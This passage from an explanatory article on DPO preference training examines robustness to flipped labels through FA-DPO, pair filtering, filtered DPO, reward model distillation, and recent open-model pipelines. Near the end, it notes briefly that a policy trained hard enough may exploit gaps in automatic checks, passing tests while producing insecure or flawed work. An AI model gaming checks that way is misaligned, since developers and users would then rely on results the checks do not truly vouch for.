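At a margin of −3, raising ε from 0 to 0.2 lowers the weight from 0.95 to 0.12. A pair with ε = 0.5 has no effect, and above 0.5 the loss treats the label as reversed.

This is sensible if the policy is already mostly right, but a policy with a mistaken preference will also discount the labels that could correct it. The flip model's convergence proof also requires the policy's preferences to be accurate already. A 68% majority could mean that 80% of people prefer the response and 20% of labels are flipped, or that 68% prefer it and every label is correct, and no loss can remove this ambiguity. FA-DPO resolves it by assuming that flips depend on its chosen features. These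 features ignore the order of the two responses, so FA-DPO can learn that labels are unreliable when the lengths differ greatly, but not that annotators favour whichever response is longer.

The researchers trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback with flips that depended on features of each pair. The win rates against the starting model, from 1,000 prompts each, were:

| Flip rate | Plain DPO | Conservative | Debiased | FA-DPO |
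|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| 10% | 60.1% | 67.8% | 56.7% | 68.5% |
| 20% | 56.4% | 66.1% | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| 30% | 64.7% | 66.6% | 57.9% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 64.4% | 67.1% | 57.8% | 69.8% |

Conservative DPO did nearly as well as FA-DPO, and debiasing did worse than no correction. This reverses the film-review results, probably because these flips weren't uniform. *ROPO* (2024), which gives less weight to pairs with uncertain labels, also stayed between 64% and 67% throughout.

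FA-DPO's advantage was much larger in ranking accuracy. With 40% of labels flipped, its implicit reward ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for plain DPO. On HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data in which the chosen and rejected responses are easy to tell apart, flipping 10% of the labels cut plain DPO's win rate from 87.0% to 34.1%, while FA-DPO's stayed at 88.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO won 59.0% of comparisons and plain DPO won 35.4%.

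These results probably make FA-DPO look better than it is. The researchers generated the flips with a logistic model on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, and flipped every pair that scored above a threshold. The errors therefore followed a rule that FA-DPO was well suited to find. Its accuracy on UltraFeedback was higher with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%. With no added flips, when only the dataset's own errors remained, FA-DPO had the same win rate as plain DPO.

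None of these corrections directly limits the probability of responses outside the data. In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked at a partial remedy. They penalised the policy when the chosen response became less probable, which leaves less probability to move to other responses. Penalising every fall kept training stable but gave worse policies than plain DPO, so their method penalises only falls beyond a fixed allowance.

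### Discarding pairs and reversing labels

A developer can also remove suspect pairs before training, but a filter that removes wrong labels will remove some correct ones too. The number of random labels needed to detect a preference grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so n pairs with flip rate ε are worth roughly n(1 − 2ε)² clean ones. By this measure, 1,000 pairs with 200 wrong labels are worth 360. Suppose that a filter catches half of the wrong labels:

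| Treatment | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Worth in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 360 |
| Discard, losing 20% of the correct labels | 740 | 100 | 394 |
| Discard, losing 30% of the correct labels | 660 | 100 | 321 |
| Reverse the labels instead, with 20% of the correct ones caught by mistake | 1,000 | 260 | 230 |

Discarding suspect pairs helps a little if the filter is fairly precise and does harm if it isn't. Reversing their labels is riskier, because it helps only if more than half of those labels are wrong. This assumes that all pairs are equally useful, but a filter tends to remove particular kinds, and the pairs it discards may be the only ones that teach a subtle distinction.

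A common filter keeps only pairs with a large difference in score. The FA-DPO experiments used a cleaner version of UltraFeedback, made by removing pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, which left 42,400 of 61,100. Such a filter removes many near-ties, where labels are least reliable, but also much of the information about small differences in quality. Leaving out less confident labels didn't help Stiennon and colleagues, and filtering gave Xu and colleagues mixed results. Developers who know how strong each preference is can also keep every pair and require a larger margin where the preference is stronger, a method Lambert describes as offset DPO in *Lecture 6*.

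Better labels on new responses may help more than filtering old ones. Chen and colleagues had language models write five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and compared two ways of choosing a preference pair from them. The first used a reward model with 8 billion parameters to score each response, then paired the highest scorer with the lowest. The second used an AI judge to compare two responses, then the winner with the next response, and so on, which takes four comparisons instead of the ten needed to compare every pair.

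Using the judge improved Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 15% with DPO and 20% with SimPO. Chen and colleagues attribute this to direct comparison being more reliable than scoring, especially on tasks unlike the reward model's training data. But a judge with 70 billion parameters gave better results than one with 8 billion, so part of the gain could come from the larger model. The procedure also relies on the judge's preferences being consistent. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the winner depends on the order of the comparisons.

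### Reward models as filters, labellers and targets

Poor responses can harm DPO even if every label is correct. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* added low-quality responses to the data for the supervised stage and left the preference data unchanged. DPO then earned less reward at the same KL divergence from the reference model, up to a divergence of about 10.

Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, studied the effect of poor responses in the preference data. A label records only that the chosen response was better than the rejected one, and both may be worse than what the policy can already write. They built one dataset in which the chosen response was the best of 16 samples, and another in which half of the chosen responses were only the better of two. A gold reward model labeled both datasets. With a very small policy (160 million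 parameters), DPO did worse on the mixed dataset, while PPO with a reward model did about equally well on both.

This is one of the clearest signs of a buffering effect, though the buffer is against weak responses rather than wrong labels. A reward model can learn what makes one weak answer better than another, and PPO then uses that model to score the policy's own answers, whereas DPO trains the policy on the weak answers themselves.

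Their method, filtered DPO, recovers this benefit without reinforcement learning. At the start of each pass over the data, the policy generates one response to every prompt. If a reward model scores that response above the chosen one, the method permanently drops the pair. With a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, filtered DPO on the mixed data did about as well as plain DPO on the better data. The reward model was trained on the same pairs, so it added no new information from humans.

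The researchers also tried a more realistic mixture with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. A quarter of the responses came from Anthropic's datasets and the rest from the starting model. GPT-4o measured how often each trained policy beat the starting model:

| Data | Plain DPO | Filtered DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| Harmlessness | 89.1% | 94.4% |

Filtered DPO restores a comparison between the training data and the policy's current ability. It still never trains on the policy's new responses, so the policy can't learn anything that the original pairs don't contain. It also loses part of DPO's compute advantage because it generates a response for every prompt on each pass. The labels in these experiments came from the gold model, so the results don't show how well the filter would handle human mistakes.

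Labeling fresh responses with a reward model restores more of what is lost, because it extends human judgments to the policy's current responses. Online DPO can do this throughout training. Many pipelines do something similar once, before training, when the starting model writes several responses to each prompt and a reward model picks the best and worst for DPO to train on. Chen and colleagues treat this as the standard way to prepare DPO data. Only the final step of such a pipeline is direct, and any bias in the reward model becomes label noise that depends on the content of the responses, which is the hardest kind to correct.

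A reward model can also give the policy a target. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) calls this reward model distillation. For each pair, training minimises

[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m]²

where r is the explicit reward and m is the policy's implicit reward for y₁ minus that for y₂. If the reward model's gap is 2 and β is 0.1, the policy stops once the log-odds between the two responses have shifted by 20 nats. The target also reflects what the reward model has learned from the whole dataset, so one wrong label need not determine it, and the method can use pairs that nobody has labelled.

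Distillation thus brings back both the finite reward gaps of two-stage RLHF and whatever averaging the reward model does. It performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. This is some evidence that a reward model can help without PPO.

The best results came from a pessimistic version, which maximises the policy's worst-case improvement over a family of plausible reward models. The gain may therefore come as much from using several reward models as from using an explicit one. Pessimism couldn't remove a bias that all the models had learned. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, a later version of the paper, acknowledges that the method still needs a reliable reward model, which has to be learned from preferences that may be noisy.

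### Training pipelines in 2025 and 2026

DPO spread quickly among developers of open models after its publication in 2023. Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant. In his 2026 lecture, Lambert gives four more recent examples, all open-weight models from the second half of 2025:

| Model | Preference training | Other details |
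|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 | DPO on reasoning traces | Follows supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 | DPO on reasoning traces | Follows supervised fine-tuning; pairs contrast a strong model with a weak one |
| LFM2 | Length-normalised DPO on partly fresh data | Comes before a final round of reinforcement learning with automatic checks |
| Nemotron 3 | DPO combined with a loss that classifies single responses as good or bad | One offline stage; a generative reward model scores the data |

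(A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes out before its answer. A generative reward model is a language model that judges responses by writing text.)

Lambert mentions a reward model in only one of these four, where it scores the data before DPO begins. Human labels are also less central than the original DPO paper might suggest. Lambert notes that most modern DPO uses preferences from a strong language model. This replaces the mistakes of tired annotators with the model's biases, which are more consistent and therefore harder to average out.

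Olmo 3's approach is the furthest from human feedback. It builds on a finding called delta learning, that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. A developer can take the chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so no person or reward model has to compare them. The flip rate is then the share of prompts on which the small model writes the better answer, which should be low for difficult tasks. But such pairs can teach only what generally separates strong models from weak ones, not whether a particular group of users wants short answers or how cautious a model should be with a medical question.

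Automatic checks go further and replace the learned reward. If a program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, run tests on code, or verify that a reply has the requested format, a developer can use the result directly in reinforcement learning. The developer can also create labels for DPO by pairing a response that passes with one that fails. Both approaches avoid disagreement between annotators and the use of a reward model whose scores become less accurate as the policy changes.

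Automatic checks can miss flaws they don't measure, though. Code can pass every test and still be unreadable or insecure, and a correct final answer can follow from a bad argument. A policy trained hard enough may learn to exploit such gaps. A program usually can't assess tone, tact, the quality of a summary or the right response to an ambiguous request, so a developer still needs human comparisons, a reward model or an AI judge for these. This is presumably why LFM2 combines preference training with automatic checks.

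All four examples come from developers of open models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest systems. Lambert observes that DPO seems to come up rarely at the frontier. He thinks it produces a good model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can produce better models. He also thinks the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice of loss. Reasoning models may further weaken the case for DPO, because developers train them mainly with reinforcement learning, and a laboratory that has already built the infrastructure for reinforcement learning gains less by avoiding it in preference training.
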